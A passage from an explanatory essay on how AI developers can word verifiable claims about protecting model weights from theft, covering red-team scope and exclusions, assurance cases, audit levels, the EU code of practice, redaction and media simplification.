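Some differences between RAND's levels are easy to see in a system's design. For example, a reviewer can establish whether a network is connected to the internet without breaking into it. Rosen said that stronger protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and limit employees' access, all of which could slow their work on models. Anthropic (2026) recorded in October 2026 that it had built a prototype of its key workflows as they would look under "extreme security practices". The prototype is useful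 preparation, but the weights are no safer until the company moves its real work onto such a system.

### What a sound claim contains

Suppose the developer in the opening case announces, "Our weights withstood a nation-state red team." The testers could have been government staff, private testers who used to work for an intelligence agency, or a commercial team following a report on a foreign state's methods. The announcement also leaves out what the testers were allowed to do. "Withstood" might mean that the defenders caught the testers or that the testers ran out of time.

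To turn this into a claim that someone could check, the developer needs to supply the details below. All the entries are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System and dates | The store holding the weights of Model A, as configured on 1 September 2026; tested from 7 September to 27 November |
| Testers | Five people from an outside firm, three of them former intelligence staff; 60 tester-weeks in total |
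| Starting access | An ordinary staff login and the network diagrams, but no source code |
| Allowed means | Public tools, known software flaws and false emails |
| Excluded means | Zero-days, implants, close access and recruitment |
| Granted steps | For the last 15 tester-weeks, help from an engineer who can request access to the weights |
| Result | The testers did not get a marker file out; they took over two servers used to build software |
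| Detection | The defenders, who did not know about the test, noticed the intrusion after nine days but never noticed the engineer |
| Attacker covered | An outside group with similar skill, effort and means, with or without one such engineer |
| Attackers not covered | Anyone with a zero-day, altered hardware, physical access or two recruited employees |
| Other evidence | A design review of how servers are bought and delivered, October 2026; none on whether staff would accept bribes |
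| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the exit control changes or the weights move to another provider |

The developer could then replace its announcement with something like this:

> Between September and November 2026, five outside testers spent 60 tester-weeks trying to copy a file stored with the weights of Model A. They used public tools and known software flaws, and one of our engineers helped them for part of the time. They did not get the file out. Our security staff noticed the intrusion after nine days but did not notice the engineer. We did not allow the testers to use unknown software flaws, altered hardware, physical entry or bribery, so we make no claim from this test about attackers who would use them, including the intelligence services of capable states. This statement expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if we change the system that limits outgoing data or move the weights.

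This announcement is less impressive than the original, but a customer or regulator can check it. It also includes useful bad news about the engineer that was missing from the original.

The developer should not write that the system stops OC3 attackers, because those attackers can use methods that these testers could not.

In the announcement, the developer also presents the 60 tester-weeks as the effort the testers spent, without promising that a thief would need as much. If breaches occur at a constant rate, 60 tester-weeks without a theft support a mean effort of at least 20 tester-weeks. Only 15 of the 60 included the engineer's help, so for an attacker with a recruited engineer, the supported mean is at least five tester-weeks.

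Detection needs its own entry because a test can fail whether or not the defenders notice the testers. If nobody notices them, the barriers have held, but a real attacker could stay and keep trying indefinitely. If the defenders detect and remove the testers on the ninth day, the weights are safe from that team, but an attacker who needed only eight days might have stolen them.

The developer will presumably repair the two captured servers, so the system will no longer be the one the testers attacked. The repair probably makes the system safer, though a hurried change can also introduce a new flaw. A short retest of the repaired servers, with its own date, would account for the change.

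The developer can add other evidence about the excluded attacks, provided it says what kind of evidence it is. For example, a design review of server deliveries is evidence about implants, but weaker evidence than an inspection in which staff looked for altered servers and found them. Governments hold some of the most relevant evidence. Rosen thinks AI companies need access to classified threat assessments, from which a developer could learn whether a foreign service is already trying to recruit its staff.

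The August report suggests when such a claim should expire. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect for several reasons. Companies keep adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, so the claim should end when the weights move to a new provider. Models are improving faster than defences, so the release of a model that is much better at finding software flaws should prompt a retest. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it blocks other ways to obtain its models' capabilities, such as training a rival model on their answers. That change is gradual, which is a good reason to give the claim a fixed expiry date as well as a list of triggers.

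### Untested paths as open doubts

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. Engineers use one to argue that a railway signal or an aircraft is safe enough. The main claim goes at the top, with supporting claims beneath it and the evidence at the bottom. An assurance case gives the developer's reasons for thinking an attacker won't succeed, unlike an attack tree, which sets out how one could.

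A reviewer can doubt any part of the argument. He may think a claim is false, for instance because two recruited employees could approve each other's requests for the weights. He may think the evidence is unreliable because the testers' login stopped working for a week. Or he may accept the evidence but think the conclusion doesn't follow. Excluding zero-days from a test raises this last kind of doubt, because the testers did fail, but their failure is little evidence of how an attacker with a zero-day would fare. More careful testing under the same rules would not remove the doubt.

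The developer records each doubt beside the claim it threatens. For the invented test above, part of the list might look like this.

| Doubt | Evidence so far | Status | What could reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker has a zero-day in the exit control | None | Open | A test in which the developer gives the testers a way through it |
| Two recruited employees approve each other's requests | None | Open | A test with two cooperating employees |
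| Someone altered a server before delivery | Design review | Partly answered | An inspection of a batch that includes altered servers |
| An attacker gets into the server hall | Guards' records | Open | A physical test, with the landlord's consent |

The exit control may have no usable flaw, even though the doubt is still open. But the developer's own rules prevented anyone from trying an attack, so it can't treat the doubt as answered just because nobody has demonstrated one. One widely used notation for assurance cases puts a small diamond under any claim that the writer has not yet supported.

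Suppose the main claim is that no capable state can steal the weights. While these doubts remain open, the developer can narrow the claim to attackers it has evidence about, or pay for the tests in the last column. It can also keep using the system and accept the risk, in which case a named executive should sign for it. Accepting the risk is often reasonable, since no company can test everything, but it leaves the main claim unsupported.

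Assurance cases can fail badly when people treat them as paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the contractor that prepared the aircraft's safety case had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, but had given its customer the impression that the work was finished. The contractor had recorded the open hazards, but the people who relied on the safety case did not know how many there were. An AI developer should therefore put the number of open doubts on the first page, next to the claim.

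### How far an auditor has checked

A developer's own account of a test may be incomplete, so readers may want an outside auditor to confirm it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of AI companies, from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 out of reach for now.

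These audit levels are easy to confuse with RAND's levels, which describe how strong an attacker the system should stop. The audit levels describe how much reason there is to believe what the company says about itself. A reader needs to know both levels, because a company could claim SL4 without being audited, and an auditor could in principle verify at AAL-4 that a company has only reached SL2.

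An auditor can read the contract, the rules of engagement and the testers' notes to confirm that the list of exclusions is complete, but cannot supply the result of an attack that nobody carried out. For example, the published claim might mention the bans on bribery and zero-days but omit that the testers were also told to stay off the backup servers. The public would have no way of knowing this, but an auditor with the contract would find it in an afternoon.

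The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Makers of the most capable models who follow its chapter on safety and security must set a "security goal" listing the attackers their protections are meant to stop. The list must include insiders, outside attackers not backed by a state, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do.

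The code does not fix a RAND level, so two companies that have signed it can aim to stop quite different attackers. It also leaves room to argue about which insiders count. A company could claim to cover insiders because it protects the weights from ordinary office staff, while excluding the engineers who can ask for access to them.

As evidence, the code provides for red-teaming and for independent external security reviews. Companies must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which should include any available reports from these external reviews, subject to confidentiality. METR (2025) has published an example company framework based mainly on this chapter, with placeholders for companies to fill in, but warns that it may not fully follow the code.

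The code requires a company to name its target attacker, and the audit levels show how far someone has checked the company's claims, so the two are useful together. But a company could meet the code's requirement for a security goal, pass a basic audit and still publish a sentence about a "nation-state red team" without listing the means of attack that the test excluded. The developer would have to add that list itself, or an auditor or regulator would have to insist on it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do much more on security and should be required to. If governments do write such requirements, rules on how to word test results would be easy to include.

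### Does a list of exclusions help attackers?

A security chief might object that publishing the excluded methods helps attackers decide where to concentrate. For example, if a developer announces that nobody tested its guards, a spy may target them.

The objection is weak for the broad classes of attack. Any capable intelligence service already knows that commercial testers rarely bribe engineers or tamper with servers in a factory, and RAND has published a list of 38 attack vectors. Such a service learns almost nothing from a sentence saying that the testers did not use zero-days. Customers and officials learn far more from it, because they are much less likely to know how these tests normally work.

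The objection is stronger for details. An attacker would benefit from knowing that one supplier refused to take part, that the testers had to stay out of a particular building, or that the monitoring software checks only a small share of the traffic on one network. The developer can leave these details out of the public version and give the full version to auditors and regulators.

Anthropic already withholds some details from its public reports. It removed an appendix and part of its description of the second-employee rule from the public version of its February report, citing public safety considerations. In the August report, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic describes certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data. It also removed caveats about six of the ten controls on the weights, without saying which.

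That last redaction makes the list much less useful to readers. A reader might care most about two of the controls, the limit on outgoing data and the second employee's approval. If the six caveats were spread at random over the ten controls, there would be only a 13 percent chance that neither of these two had one. The reader knows that the list is less reassuring than it looks but not which controls have caveats, so he has to treat every control as doubtful. Anthropic could probably have said more without helping a thief, for example whether any of the caveats concern the attackers it claims to stop.

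The full version is useful to the public only if someone independent reads it. METR did this for a different part of the February report, on the risks of automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence that the public can't see. METR (2026) also published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on what changed between them.

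Nothing in that arrangement would prevent a similar review of weight security, although the reviewers would need different skills and stricter secrecy. The obstacle may be that nobody has to request one. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, to request an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should at least do so next time.

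Before releasing a redacted claim, a developer could ask two people which attackers the system has been shown to resist: one who has seen only the public version and one who has read the full version. If the first person names a stronger attacker than the second, the developer has removed too much. Under this test, the developer can leave out the name of the product that controls outgoing data, but has to keep the fact that the testers were not allowed to attack that product.

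### Readers who forget the limits

A developer can state every limit correctly and still mislead people, because journalists, customers and politicians will shorten its claim. They may turn "Five outside testers did not get a file out in 60 tester-weeks" into "independent experts found the weights secure".

Coverage of the December 2026 report gives a small example of how a rating gets simplified. Rosen told the Financial Times that the two companies were not fully at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups. In the same article, Gupta writes that the reviews suggest the companies' protections "can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers". That would follow if the companies had reached SL3, but if they fall slightly short, their ability to stop criminals is in doubt too. Within a few paragraphs, the article had turned a mostly alarming rating into reassurance about criminals.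 One article can't show how often this happens, but the pressure to simplify would be greater if the developer's marketing staff wrote the first summary.

Similar names make the confusion worse. Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 differ by one letter, and both concern the protection of model weights, but only RAND's level covers insiders with significant access. Anthropic's phrase "most attackers" can also mislead. It may well be accurate as a count, since petty criminals far outnumber intelligence services, but a reader who hears that a company is protected against most attackers will probably think it is protected against most of the danger. For the most valuable models, a large part of the danger comes from the few attackers the phrase leaves out.

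If developers published nothing about their tests, the public would have to rely on people like the two unnamed sources in the Financial Times report, whose rating Reuters could not verify and whose methods Anthropic disputes. Critics would also lose the main benefit of a bounded claim, which is being able to point to a specific gap and ask what the company is doing about it.

The developer can make its claim harder to shorten misleadingly by putting the main exclusion in the same sentence as the result: "Outside testers who were not allowed to use unknown software flaws or bribery failed to copy the weights." A journalist would then have to remove the exclusion deliberately, whereas an exclusion on page 40 could be left out by accident. The developer can also avoid calling its testers a "nation-state red team" just because some of them once worked for a government.

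It would also help if the developer publicly corrected mistakes that make it look good, such as when a newspaper or a salesman turns the result into a claim about foreign intelligence services. It will be tempted to let them stand. A regulator could remove the temptation by treating a shortened claim in the developer's own advertising as a false statement about its security, whatever the full report says.
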